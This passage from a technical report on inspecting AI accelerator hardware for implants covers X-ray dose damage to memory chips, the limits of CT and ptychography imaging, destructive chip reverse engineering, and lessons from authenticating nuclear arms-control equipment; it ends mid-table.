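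These first errors don't necessarily corrupt a file, because flash controllers store extra bits that let them correct a limited number of mistakes. Before any exposure, Kumari and colleagues' chip had up to about ten wrong bits in each 8-kilobyte page, which ordinary error correction handles easily. It averaged 17 after 10 Gy of gamma rays, while a chip with its packaging removed averaged about 120 after 10 Gy of X-rays. The same nominal dose can therefore cause several times more errors with X-rays than with gamma rays. The researchers suspect that tungsten and other heavy metals inside the chip increased the energy reaching the oxide.

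Rohona and Bastin (2018), in *X-ray Inspection of Radiation Sensitive Devices*, tested automotive NAND chips with built-in error correction. At 80 kV and 3 W, a 15 nm chip passed a data check after one five-minute exposure and failed after the second. With a 150 µm zinc filter, another chip of the same model survived six exposures and failed after the seventh. Two samples of a different manufacturer's 20 nm chip each survived only one exposure with the same filter and settings, although the testers had expected the larger cells to do better. At 60 kV and 2 W, still with the filter, a chip survived five exposures. The tests used only one or two chips per setting, and a chip that passed could have been close to the limit of its error correction.

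Most newer NAND chips stack their cells in many layers and store charge in an insulating film instead of a floating gate. *Total Ionizing Dose Effects in Advanced 28 nm Charge Trapping 3D NAND* (2025), from the Harbin Institute of Technology, reports that the number of errors depended on both the dose and the data stored in the chip. A test that fills the memory with a single pattern could therefore underestimate the errors in real files.

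### DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

In *DRAM damage due to X-Ray Inspections Post PCB Assembly*, Intel engineers Gupta, Chng and colleagues tested DRAM mounted in the same package as a processor. They exposed the memory to X-rays in steps of 0.5 Gy and ran a standard memory test after each one. According to the version printed in SMT007 Magazine in April 2025, the DRAM still passed at 3.5 Gy, about three times its manufacturer's limit. The engineers warn that it may still be less reliable over years of use.

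A memory test can easily miss this sort of damage. If a chip refreshes its cells every 64 milliseconds, a cell whose retention time has dropped from two seconds to 0.2 will still pass. It may fail later in a hot server, because heat increases leakage. Goiffon, Bilba and colleagues (2020), in *Radiation Induced Variable Retention Time in Dynamic Random Access Memories*, found that gamma rays and neutrons can also make a cell's retention time vary, so the same cell could pass one test and fail a later one.

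The Intel test is the closest evidence for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM beside the processor in most AI accelerators, but the comparison is weak. An accelerator with 192 GB of this memory has about 1.5 trillion cells. If X-rays weakened only one cell in a billion, about 1,500 would be affected. Error correction could probably handle most of them, since they would rarely fall in the same block of data. A proper test would expose complete accelerators to X-rays, then run them hot for months alongside unexposed ones.

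### What rewriting and heating can repair

Rewriting a flash chip from a good copy of its data replaces the lost charge and corrects wrong bits. It does not remove charge trapped in the oxide or repair defects there, both of which can let electrons leak off the gate faster and shorten how long the chip keeps the new data. In *UT8QNF8M8 64Mb QCOTS Nor Flash X-ray Inspection Considerations* (2025), Frontgrade tells customers to reprogram its NOR chip after any X-ray inspection, but does not guarantee normal data retention even then.

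Erasing a flash chip before the scan could make the lasting damage worse. Buddhanoy and Ray found more oxide damage in erased cells than in programmed ones (*Electrostatic Shielding of NAND Flash Memory from Ionizing Radiation*). An inspector should therefore leave the data in place during the scan and rewrite it afterward.

DRAM needs no rewriting because it starts empty each time the server boots, but cells weakened by X-rays stay weak. Heating a chip, or annealing it, can release some trapped charge in both flash and DRAM. This is practical for a loose chip in a laboratory, but baking a complete accelerator board could harm other parts. No standard treatment restores a board to its original condition.

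### How much dose is acceptable

Published limits have become much stricter. Bernard and Blish's *Considerations for Minimizing Radiation Doses to Components during X-ray Inspection* (2005) gave approximate damage thresholds of 50 to 150 Gy for flash and 150 to 500 Gy for DRAM. Renesas' *X-ray Inspection and Radiation Effect* (2023) advises staying below 1 Gy for ordinary chips. NXP's *Process for X-ray Inspection of Packaged Semiconductor Parts* (2021) recommends far less than 1 Gy, including any repeat inspections. Texas Instruments says on its support forum that most of its products are not sensitive to typical inspections, which stay under 1 Gy.

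Limits for chips with flash inside are lower still. Microchip's *PCB Inspection Guidelines* set a limit of 0.15 Gy, with a zinc filter, for two families of programmable chips, and Cypress recommends no more than 0.1 Gy for its flash memory. These limits are lower than the doses at which chips usually fail because manufacturers have to allow for the weakest cells and for data that must last many years.

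X-ray doses vary even more between machines than dose limits do. *Filter optimization for X-ray inspection of surface-mounted ICs* (Blish, Li and Lehtonen, 2002) reports that some suppliers' machines gave the silicon as little as 0.0006 Gy, while others might give up to 10,000 times as much. In 2023, ViTrox developed a low-dose version of its production machine to meet a 30 mGy (0.03 Gy) criterion, and it says doses at some customers' sites were 15 mGy or less.

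The table puts these figures in order. They come from different materials and X-ray energies, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Exposure or limit | Dose (Gy) |
|---|---|
| Screening of chips shipped as baggage or cargo (Blish and colleagues) | 0.0005 or less |
| Low-dose production scan (ViTrox) | 0.015 or less |
| Criterion for that machine (ViTrox) | 0.03 |
| Recommended limit for flash (Cypress) | 0.1 |
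| Recommended limit for two programmable chip families (Microchip) | 0.15 |
| First errors in three-bit NAND (Gadlage and colleagues) | 0.5 |
| General limit for ordinary chips (Renesas) | 1 |
| DRAM still passing a memory test (Gupta and colleagues) | 3.5 |
| Half-hour flat X-ray inspection (Sharma and colleagues) | about 15 |
| First errors in one-bit NAND (Sharma and colleagues) | 75–150 |
| CT scan (Sharma and colleagues) | 150–200 |
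| First errors in an old NOR chip (Sharma and colleagues) | 250–450 |

The CT scan delivered at least 10,000 times the dose of the low-dose production scan and at least 150 times the general limit. A production scan is within every limit in the table.

### Reducing the dose

Low-energy X-rays do the most harm to memory chips and contribute the least to the image, because silicon absorbs them before they reach the detector. Sharma and colleagues exposed NOR flash chips to X-rays at individual energies between 7 and 25 keV and found that 12 keV corrupted data fastest. The metal filters that operators use to reduce beam hardening also remove most of these low-energy rays. By the attenuation law, 150 µm of zinc transmits about 0.02 percent of a 15 keV beam but 83 percent of a 60 keV beam.

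In Sharma and colleagues' machine at 120 kV, 0.4 mm of aluminum cut the dose rate from 3.85 to 0.86 Gy a minute, and 0.3 mm of copper cut it to 0.19. Estimates for thinner zinc foil disagree. Bernard and Blish expect 100 to 150 µm to reduce the dose a hundredfold, but Rohona and Bastin expect 150 µm to reduce it only fivefold. The reduction depends on how many low-energy rays the tube, tray and package let through. Filters can also be too strong. Gupta and colleagues found that copper reduced the dose most but spoiled the image, while aluminum of the same thickness preserved it.

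The dose rate falls with the square of the distance from the X-ray source. Bernard and Blish moved a small board from 2 to 6.9 mm away, which cut the dose rate to a twelfth. The greater distance lowered the magnification, but the image was still nearly as useful for checking solder.

The direction of the beam matters too. When Sharma and colleagues turned a NOR chip so that its copper mounting plate faced the source, six hours at the highest dose rate they had measured (120 kV, 24 W) caused no errors. NXP likewise recommends X-raying chips from the back. Gupta and colleagues found that the circuit board itself absorbs much of the radiation, so an operator can protect memory chips by keeping the board between them and the source. This works in laminography, where the source can stay on one side, but not in a full CT scan.

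Dogan and colleagues used a lead sheet to protect the parts of a board they weren't studying. This is sensible for a solder check, but in a search for implants it would leave an uninspected area where an intruder would know to expect one.

### Why finer images need so much more dose

An X-ray image is a count of photons, and the count varies randomly. If a detector pixel receives N photons on average, the random variation is about √N, or a fraction 1/√N of the total. Suppose the inspector wants to see a feature one voxel across, and call the voxel width a. The feature changes the beam by an amount proportional to its thickness, a. The number of photons crossing it is proportional to its area, a², times the number of photons per unit area, Φ. The visibility of the feature above the noise is therefore

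signal / noise ∝ a × √(Φ a²) = a² √Φ

To keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant as the voxel width a shrinks, the number of photons per unit area, Φ, has to rise as 1/a⁴. At a fixed X-ray energy, dose is proportional to Φ, so it also rises as 1/a⁴. Halving the voxel width halves the signal, so each voxel needs four times as many photons. Those photons pass through a quarter of the area, so the dose is 16 times higher.

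Renesas gives the rule that ten times the magnification means 100 times the dose rate, which is consistent with a 10,000-fold rise in total dose. The dose rate rises because the chip is closer to the source. The smaller features also have a tenth of the contrast, so the exposure must last 100 times as long for equally clear images.

An inspector can sometimes use less dose than the fourth-power rule implies. A via that runs through the whole board does not get thinner when the voxels shrink, so in a flat X-ray the dose needs to rise only about fourfold each time the voxel size is halved. Solder and copper may also stand out well enough in a noisier image. But faint features, such as a thin trace under a large package, need close to the full fourth-power increase.

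### Scanning the same board repeatedly

Bernard and Blish stress that dose is cumulative, so a second identical inspection doubles it. ViTrox does not state the voxel size behind its 15 mGy figure, so the table uses an assumed size of 30 µm, the coarsest setting on ViTrox's machine, and applies the fourth-power rule.

| Voxel size | Dose per scan | Scans within 0.1 Gy | Scans within 1 Gy |
|---|---|---|---|
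| 30 µm | 0.015 Gy | 6 | 66 |
| 15 µm | 0.24 Gy | 0 | 4 |
| 10 µm | 1.2 Gy | 0 | 0 |
| 6 µm | 9.4 Gy | 0 | 0 |

At 30 µm, one scan a year for five years adds up to 0.075 Gy, which is within Cypress's limit for flash. Monthly scans would exceed that limit in the seventh month and reach 0.9 Gy after five years. A thick accelerator board that needs twice the exposure would reach these doses in half the time. X-rays taken at the factory, including any after repairs, also count toward the total. A customer requirement quoted in *DS90UB971-Q1*, a thread on the Texas Instruments forum, obliges the supplier to set a maximum number of X-ray passes and a total dose for each part. An inspector who scans the same boards repeatedly would need similar records of scans and dose.

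Firmware is probably safer than these limits suggest if it is stored in NOR flash like the chip Sharma and colleagues tested. That chip would show its first errors after more than 16,000 scans at 0.015 Gy each, or about 27 scans at 9.4 Gy each. Three-bit NAND could show errors after 34 scans at the lower dose if nobody rewrote its data between scans, so it makes sense to remove solid-state drives and inspect them separately.

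Rewriting the firmware after each scan would restore the charge in the memory cells, but it could also erase malicious code before anyone had seen it, or give someone a chance to add some. The inspector should copy the firmware before the scan, read it again afterward and compare the two. A few scattered wrong bits would suggest radiation, whereas a changed block of code would need another explanation. The inspector can then load a manufacturer-signed copy. Rewriting the chip does not repair the lasting damage to the oxide, which accumulates with each scan.

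## Imaging the inside of chips and packages

An implant can sit inside a package, beside or on top of a genuine die, or be part of the die itself. CT can reveal an extra die. Changes to a die's circuits are far too small for any board scanner to show, and the instruments that can resolve them image only a tiny piece of a chip at a time.

### A second die in a cable connector

In December 2024, the industrial CT scanner maker Lumafield published scans of a USB-C cable called the O.MG. The cable looks ordinary but can record keystrokes or type commands into the computer it is plugged into. The security researcher Mike Grover designed it for security testers, and prices start at about $120.

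The scans showed an antenna and a microcontroller, a small self-contained computer chip, inside the connector. They also showed a second die in the microcontroller's package. According to Tom's Hardware's *USB-C cable CT scan reveals sinister active electronics*, this die was practically invisible in an ordinary flat X-ray. Even in the CT data, finding the extra set of bond wires leading to it took close inspection and some adjustment of the display settings. CyberInsider's *O.MG Cable scan is a wake-up call for hardware security* describes the die as a storage chip wired to the microprocessor.

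The wires were the best clue because they absorb more X-rays than the dies. By the attenuation law, a silicon die 0.1 mm thick absorbs less than 1 percent of a 60 keV beam, while a gold wire 18 µm thick absorbs about 15 percent. In a flat image, the wires of both dies overlap and look like one set, but CT separates them by height.

This supports d'Antoine's warning, after the Supermicro story, that a top-down X-ray does not show an extra piece of silicon in a package. But a company that sells CT scanners did the demonstration, and the people looking at the images knew the device was a hacking tool.

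A flat X-ray would probably have been enough to show that this cable was suspicious. Lumafield's Jon Bruner wrote that such images can reveal major departures from an expected design, including an antenna and a chip. Lumafield also scanned a basic Amazon cable, which was much simpler inside, but it had earlier found sophisticated electronics in an expensive Apple cable. Only a genuine cable of the same model would therefore be a fair reference.

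### What CT shows inside a package

An inexpensive camera sensor can serve as the X-ray detector for package-scale CT. In *Absorption and Phase-Contrast Microtomography Using Direct X-Ray Detection*, Corzi, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used one to scan an amplifier chip in a package measuring 2.9 × 2.8 mm. The scan took about 4.2 hours, had a resolution of about 21 µm, and clearly showed the metal terminals and the gold bond wires, which were about 18 µm thick.

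Larger objects need coarser voxels, but these can still reveal solder connections. Zeiss' *Advanced semiconductor packaging* presents a scan of a smartphone's main board with 10 µm voxels that shows the solder balls under the processor and the smaller solder bumps under a flash memory chip. An inspector with a similar image of a genuine package for comparison could notice an added die by its connections, or a substituted die by a different outline or bump pattern.

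The packages on accelerator boards are more complicated because they contain stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A white paper from Excillum, which makes X-ray sources, describes the micrometer-scale solder bumps that join the dies in such a stack. An extra die would probably add another layer of bumps. A three-dimensional image with small enough voxels would let an inspector count the layers.

None of this shows what the circuits do. *A CT scanner reveals surprises inside the 386 processor's ceramic package* (2025) explains that in the Intel 386, a 1980s processor, the spacing of the package's pins is about 2,500 times that of the circuitry on the die. The pins are 2.54 mm apart, so the circuitry is on a scale of about 1 µm. The finest wires in current processors are only tens of nanometers apart.

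Factories can buy much sharper X-ray machines than those they use for boards. Omron's *VT-X950 3D-AXI Automated X-Ray Inspection System* advertises 0.2 µm per pixel for inspecting the bumps between bonded chips during semiconductor production. Resolution is coarser than pixel size, because an image needs at least two pixels to separate a line from the gap beside it. It also depends on the size of the X-ray spot. In Excillum's tests, a 0.3 µm spot fully separated lines of 0.25 µm but could not resolve lines of 0.1 µm. These sharper machines can therefore check the connections between dies, but not the transistors or the finest wiring.

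### Ptychography

No X-ray lens can focus well enough to show the smallest structures in a chip, so ptychography replaces the lens with computation. The operator sends a coherent beam, whose waves are in step like those of a laser, through a small spot on the sample. The wires there scatter the waves, which interfere and form a pattern of light and dark on a detector several meters away.

One such diffraction pattern isn't enough to reconstruct the wires, because the detector records the brightness of the waves but not their phase, which is how far each wave is through its cycle. The operator moves the sample by less than the width of the beam, records another pattern, and repeats this across a grid, so that neighboring spots overlap and each piece of the sample contributes to several patterns. A computer then searches for the one image that would produce all of them. Repeating the process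 from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe how their team first tried X-ray imaging on an Intel processor that cost about $50. They removed the packaging and cut out a cylinder 10 µm wide, thin enough for X-rays to pass through from every side. The images, published in 2017, showed the copper wiring in three dimensions. But the team had to choose which part to image in advance and destroy the chip to reach it.

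In *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2019) avoided the cutting by combining ptychography with laminography. They worked at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays). The sample was a bare chip 2.5 mm square, made with 16 nm technology. Because the beam could penetrate only about 30 µm, they polished the silicon base down to 20 µm.

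An overview scan of a 300 µm square at 500 nm resolution took 30 hours. The team then imaged a circle 40 µm across within that area at 19 nm resolution, which took 60 hours and about 1.4 million diffraction patterns. The second scan resolved the wiring down to the lowest layer, although detail was poorer vertically than horizontally, as is usual in laminography.

Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Scan*, then compared the image with the chip's design file. They replaced a small part of the wiring pattern in the file with a fake one, and their software found the mismatch. This is the best evidence that golden-reference comparison can work at the scale of a chip's wiring. It is only a first test, because the researchers altered the file instead of the chip, changed only one small region, and did not report a false call rate.

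### The 4-nanometer scan

In 2024 the Swiss team reached a resolution of 4 nm, a record for this kind of imaging. The main obstacle had been blur from long exposures. Taking several short exposures at each position instead of one long one revealed a slight wobble in the X-ray beam, which the team then corrected for. Collecting the data took 40 hours (Physics Today, 2024). The sample came from a commercial AMD processor and was less than 5 µm across (eeNews Europe, *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*).

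*High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the 4 nm figure as tomography, and the team imaged a cut-out piece. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* wrongly attributes the figure to laminography, which would mean the team had imaged an intact die at that resolution.

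Baohua Niu, an Intel engineer quoted in the article, says the X-ray images are four or five times coarser than those from transmission electron microscopy. But they can extend 5 µm into the chip, whereas transmission electron microscopy images a slice only 10 to 30 nm thick. This greater depth makes the X-ray images useful for finding faults.

Scans will probably become much faster. Physics Today reported that an upgrade of the synchrotron could in theory cut the scan time from 40 hours to one. The upgrade is now complete, and Holler (2026) describes new optics and a faster shutter to handle the more powerful beam. But Aidukas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such methods still lacked the throughput for large-scale inspection of microchips. They are working on scanning patterns that take advantage of the layered structure of chips, which would save time and reduce radiation damage.

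### Tabletop instruments

Few inspectors have access to a synchrotron. NIST and Sandia National Laboratories have been developing a laboratory instrument with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. One of the instrument's purposes is to check chips from outside suppliers for unwanted structures (Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues, 2022, *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography*).

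The instrument's electron microscope focuses its beam on a thin metal layer deposited on the sample. The layer emits X-rays from a spot about 100 nm wide, and these pass through the circuit and spread out toward a detector. In the current version, the source is 10.26 µm from the circuit and the detector is 256 mm away, which gives a magnification of about 25,000.

The prototype collected X-rays slowly because it had only 240 sensors, so Szypryt and colleagues designed a 3,000-sensor version that they expected to be up to 60 times as fast. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) instead attached a commercial detector that counts individual X-ray photons. It scanned about 1,200 µm³ of a chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for the old sensors. The team found that less than two hours of data would have given an equally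 good image.

The resolution of 75 to 80 nm was enough to show wires 160 nm wide. The chip used 130 nm technology, state of the art in the early 2000s. Fonseca and colleagues expect their next experiment to double the resolution, but even that would be too coarse for the finest wiring in a current accelerator.

Preparation is also a serious obstacle to using the instrument for inspection. The chip had been thinned until only 3.3 µm of circuitry and 8.6 µm of silicon remained, then coated with platinum. Szypryt and colleagues acknowledge that the chip no longer works, so it could not go back on a board. They call the method non-destructive because they can repeat the measurement.

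### From a chip to a whole board

The table gives the estimated time each instrument would take to image one square centimeter of chip at the speed its developers reported, assuming no overlap between imaged areas. The largest accelerator dies are about eight square centimeters.

| Scan | Area imaged | Resolution | Time | Time for 1 cm² at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron overview, 2019 | 300 × 300 µm | 500 nm | 30 hours | 4 years |
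| NIST tabletop instrument, 2026 | About 25 × 10 µm | 75–80 nm | 10 hours | 460 years |
| Synchrotron close-up, 2019 | Circle 40 µm across | 19 nm | 60 hours | 540 years |
| Synchrotron record, 2024 | Pillar under 5 µm across | 4 nm | 40 hours | At least 23,000 years |

Levi and Aeppli's article includes the claim that no hardware Trojan can hide from their technique. This may be true of the area under the beam, but they accept that scanning a whole chip at the highest resolution would be impractical, and they suggest zooming in on an area of interest. That works well for an engineer who knows roughly where a fault is, but an inspector looking for an implant usually doesn't know where to look.

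They also expect brighter synchrotrons and better optics to eventually provide 10,000 times as many usable X-rays. If speed rose in proportion, the 540 years would shrink to about 20 days. That would be fast enough to check one chip from an important batch, but too slow to check every chip.

A board is far larger still. The number of voxels in a scan is the volume of the board divided by the volume of one voxel:

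number of voxels = (400 mm × 500 mm × 3 mm) / a³

where a is the voxel width. Advanced chips hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimeter, according to *New X-ray world record*, so each transistor takes up a square about 100 nm wide. The table compares this with the voxels.

| Voxel width | Voxels in the board | Data at two bytes per voxel | Compared with transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
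| 10 µm | 6 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 terabytes | One voxel covers 10,000 transistors |
| 1 µm | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 petabytes | One voxel covers 100 transistors |
| 4 nm | 9 × 10²¹ | 19 zettabytes (19 billion terabytes) | One transistor covers about 600 voxels |

A production machine could complete the 10 µm scan in about 15 minutes at the speeds vendors advertise. A 1 µm scan is already unrealistic. With a detector 2,000 pixels wide, each field would be 2 mm across, so the board would need 50,000 fields. At six minutes per field, the exposure time in the *LaminoDiff* experiments, the scan would take about seven months. The X-ray source would also have to be very close to the board, where tall components would get in the way, and the dose would far exceed what the memory chips can tolerate.

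The 4 nm row is useful only for comparison. The Swiss team collected about 14,000 resolution elements per second, or 2 billion in 40 hours. If each element is a 4 nm cube, the scan covered about 130 µm³. The board's volume is nearly 5 trillion times as large. Most of the board is plastic, copper and solder, which nobody needs to see that finely. But even the wiring layers of one large accelerator die, if they are 10 µm thick, have about 60 million times the scanned volume.

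### Changes that a board scan cannot show

If someone replaces a die with another that has the same outline and bump pattern, the two packages will look the same in a scan with 10 µm voxels. A finer scan might reveal the switch, because a chip's upper wiring layers are much coarser than its lower ones. The 500 nm overview that Holler and colleagues made might therefore be enough to distinguish two unrelated designs. But it took 30 hours to cover less than a tenth of a square millimeter, on a chip already removed from its package.

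A small change to the logic of a genuine design is harder to find. At a density of 100 million transistors per square millimeter, 1,000 added transistors occupy 10 µm², a tenth of the area of one 10 µm voxel. The die outline, bumps and upper wiring could all stay the same.

Doping, the addition of small amounts of other elements to silicon, determines how each transistor behaves. A change in doping can alter a circuit without changing its wiring, so an image of the wiring can still match the design file. Holler and colleagues propose detecting the added elements by X-ray fluorescence, which laboratories that check for counterfeit chips use to find lead in a chip's legs. Their paper does not report testing this on a chip.

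Altered firmware changes only the charge stored in memory cells, and an inspector has to read it out electronically.

### Taking chips apart

The established way to check the circuits on a die destroys it. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes the usual procedure. A technician dissolves the plastic package with acid and often cuts through one chip to learn the thickness and material of each layer. On another chip, the technician removes the layers one at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions.

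A scanning electron microscope photographs each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles and aligns the layers, then identifies the wires, vias and transistors. The result is a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and their connections. An analyst can compare it with the intended design.

Electron microscopes can also image the doped regions that an ordinary X-ray misses. Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, took apart a smart card chip and used existing software to label the images. The software was 99 percent accurate on metal layers, 94 percent on doped layers and 86 percent on polysilicon, the material of the transistor gates. If these figures are shares of pixels, even 99 percent accuracy leaves about 650 wrong pixels in each 256 × 256 image. A careless comparison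 with the design file would produce many false calls.

Mistakes during preparation can be irreversible. Dust can hide part of a circuit, and uneven polishing can leave residue or remove wires before the microscope has photographed them. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, and that people will still have to correct the software's output. The preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars.

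Published research is also well behind the chips that an inspector of AI hardware would need to check. Most of the papers that named a chip's generation studied technologies introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four studied FinFETs, the three-dimensional transistors adopted around 2012, and none studied the gate-all-around transistors that followed around 2022. Karadağ and colleagues say that current generations therefore cannot be properly verified. But their survey covers only public, peer-reviewed work, and they note that practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain assurance, so government laboratories and chip makers may be able to do more than the papers show.

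The analyst also needs a trustworthy layout for comparison, but chip designers guard their layouts closely. As a partial solution, Lee and colleagues trained image-recognition software entirely on synthetic pictures of circuits. It did better on real images than software trained on a small set of real ones. A chip owner could give such software to an outside laboratory without revealing the design, but the laboratory would still need the real layout to decide whether the chip matched it.

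How much a destroyed sample reveals about the surviving chips depends on how the tampering happened. If someone altered the masks, the patterns from which the factory prints a chip's layers, every die made from those masks has the change, and one perfectly examined sample would expose it. If someone swapped only a few packages after manufacture, a handful of samples would probably miss them. A verified die can serve as a golden reference for the rest of its batch, but the comparison has to rely on electrical measurements and coarser images, because examining the other dies as closely would destroy them too.

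## Trust in the reference: equipment checks in nuclear arms control

In nuclear arms control, the country under inspection often supplies the equipment inspectors use. When Russian inspectors visited the United States in the early 2000s, the Americans would not let them examine secret weapon components directly, and instead showed them a green light on a radiation detector as confirmation that the components were real. One Russian remarked that this proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019). An inspector who compares a company's server boards with the company's own reference, on the company's own X-ray machine, could make the same complaint.

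### A device both sides must trust

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) sets out two requirements for the measuring device. The host, whose weapons are under inspection, must be sure that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that its results are true. The host's check is called certification, and the inspector's is called authentication.

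Most designs satisfy the host with an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that hides the measurement and reveals only whether the item passed. The barrier also hides whatever the inspector could have used to spot a false result. Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, because the other could tamper with it afterward.

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the UK–Norway Initiative, the first attempt by a country with nuclear weapons and one without to work on such problems together. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an information barrier that the two countries designed jointly, with each building its own prototype. The device measured gamma rays, checked whether their energies matched the declared material, lit a green or red lamp and deleted the data. Its modules were made from ordinary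 commercial parts. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap out any module and could then examine it for alterations. Afterward they could examine every module except the data processor, which had handled the secret measurement.

In June 2009 the teams acted out the dismantling of a bomb, with Norway as the nuclear power and radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The device confirmed the material all four times. But the teams only pretended to authenticate the equipment, so the exercise didn't test whether inspectors would notice a rigged device.

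Norway and the United Kingdom tested a small golden-reference comparison. The host supplied seals for containers and doors, and the inspectors added glitter in glue, which set in a random pattern that would be hard to copy. To check a seal, the inspectors switched rapidly between photographs of the glitter, which makes any difference appear to blink. They did this in their own room with their own software, and the two countries judged it very effective. The host still supplied the equipment used inside the facility, so a rigged camera could in principle have deceived the inspectors.

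### Taking some units away

Random selection lets an inspector examine equipment without touching the unit that measures the secret item. In the procedure described by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, the host presents several supposedly identical units. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes one or more of the others home, with time to dismantle them completely. Neither side knows in advance which unit will serve which purpose, so the host can't rig only the one used for the measurement.

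Suppose the host supplies ten units and has altered one. An inspector who examines three of them will find it 30 percent of the time:

P(found) = 1 − (9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8) = 0.3

If the host alters one unit, the inspector has a 30 percent chance of examining it. The alteration helps the host only if that unit is the one used, and the chance of that is 10 percent. The other 60 percent of the time, the unit is left over as a spare. The table shows what happens if the host alters more units, assuming that the inspector examines three, uses one, and recognizes any alteration in a unit examined.

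| Altered units out of ten | Inspector finds an alteration | Host uses an altered unit undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 7 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The host's chance of success never exceeds about 13 percent, however many units it alters, and at that maximum it is four times as likely to get caught as to succeed. A government that values the agreement would probably not take that risk. Examining more units makes cheating riskier, but a single altered unit still has a 10 percent chance of being the one in use, and only a larger batch lowers that chance.

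The result in the last row of the table holds only if the inspector can recognize an alteration. If all ten units share an alteration the inspector cannot recognize, the chance of finding it falls from 100 percent to zero. The three units examined would match one another, and examining 30 more from the same source would not help. Random selection can show that the units are alike, but not that their common design is free of alterations. A customer who compares server boards from a single factory has the same problem if the factory altered all of them.

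MacArthur and colleagues propose that both sides develop the device together and each keep an identical "gold copy". The inspector can then compare the units taken home with a design that the inspector's own engineers helped create. This protects against changes the host makes later, but not against a flaw in a commercial chip that both sides bought.

Random selection also fails if someone swaps the chosen unit before it is used. In December 2010 the UK–Norway teams tried the method on seals rather than the measuring device. The British hosts were under instructions to put security first. The Norwegian inspectors chose two sets of seals at random. They took one set away and tested it destructively, while the hosts carried the other in a clear plastic bag that the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight. According to NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (2012), both sides lost sight of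 the seals at times before the hosts applied them. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), a presentation to treaty members, concludes that random selection only partly made up for the host's control of the equipment. The inspectors completed their visit but had little confidence in the results, mostly because the hosts had restricted what they could see and learn.

A small bag of seals was hard to watch for part of a day, so a rack of servers would be much harder to watch for months. MacArthur and colleagues recommend building equipment from modules, so the inspector can take home a few pieces instead of a whole machine. They warn against making the modules too small, because small items are easier to lose track of.

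By 2015 the device could measure real plutonium, and the team had written its software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to authenticate. But *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) still calls the device a research tool, and describes authenticating equipment and keeping it under watch as elaborate and time-consuming. *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) describes how Norwegian researchers later used spent nuclear fuel to test the method.

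### Processors from the 1970s

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) argue that about 30 years of research have produced no accepted device for such measurements because of distrust of the electronics. They propose using a processor so old and simple that both sides can trust it. Their prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor.

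A small, slow chip like the 6502 is easier to trust because it has little room for hidden functions. Enthusiasts have worked out its complete circuit from photographs of the die, and others have rebuilt it from individual transistors, so an inspector has a detailed public reference. The chip's age also helps, because its designers in the 1970s could not have planned to defeat a warhead inspection whose equipment did not yet exist.

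The prototype makes its own comparison with a reference. It sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts with a template from a trusted item:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in range i, Tᵢ is the count in the template, and a small total means a close match. The researchers made 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little radioactive cesium added. The results fell into two clearly separate groups, and each measurement took two to three minutes. This shows that the old processor is powerful enough for the job, but nobody tried to rig the computer during the experiment.

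Kütt and Glaser built two new circuit cards for the prototype to power the detector and digitize its signals, and a rigged card could feed false numbers to a genuine processor. The 6502 is also still in production, so a cheat could have an altered version made and print an old date on it, as sellers of counterfeit chips do. The researchers plan to look for ways to confirm that a chip is genuine, such as comparing it with the known design under a high-resolution X-ray microscope. This comparison is far more realistic for the 6502, with features 8 µm wide, than for a modern accelerator.

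A 6502 processor would be too slow to compare images of server boards. The 6502 prototype needs about 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray. At that rate, just reading the 22 billion voxels in a 30 µm scan of an accelerator board would take almost 13 days. An inspector would therefore need a modern computer and a different reason to trust it.

### Who could hold the reference for a server board

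Proposals for AI agreements assume similarly capable opponents. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect attempts to evade inspection to come from well-resourced governments. In one of their methods, an inspector would rerun some of a data center's work on computers that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". They also argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. This is encouraging for board inspection, because an inspector may be able to look at a board directly, which is rarely possible with a warhead.

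Someone still has to hold the reference, and each possible holder has a different weakness.

| Holder | Main advantage | How the reference could mislead |
|---|---|---|
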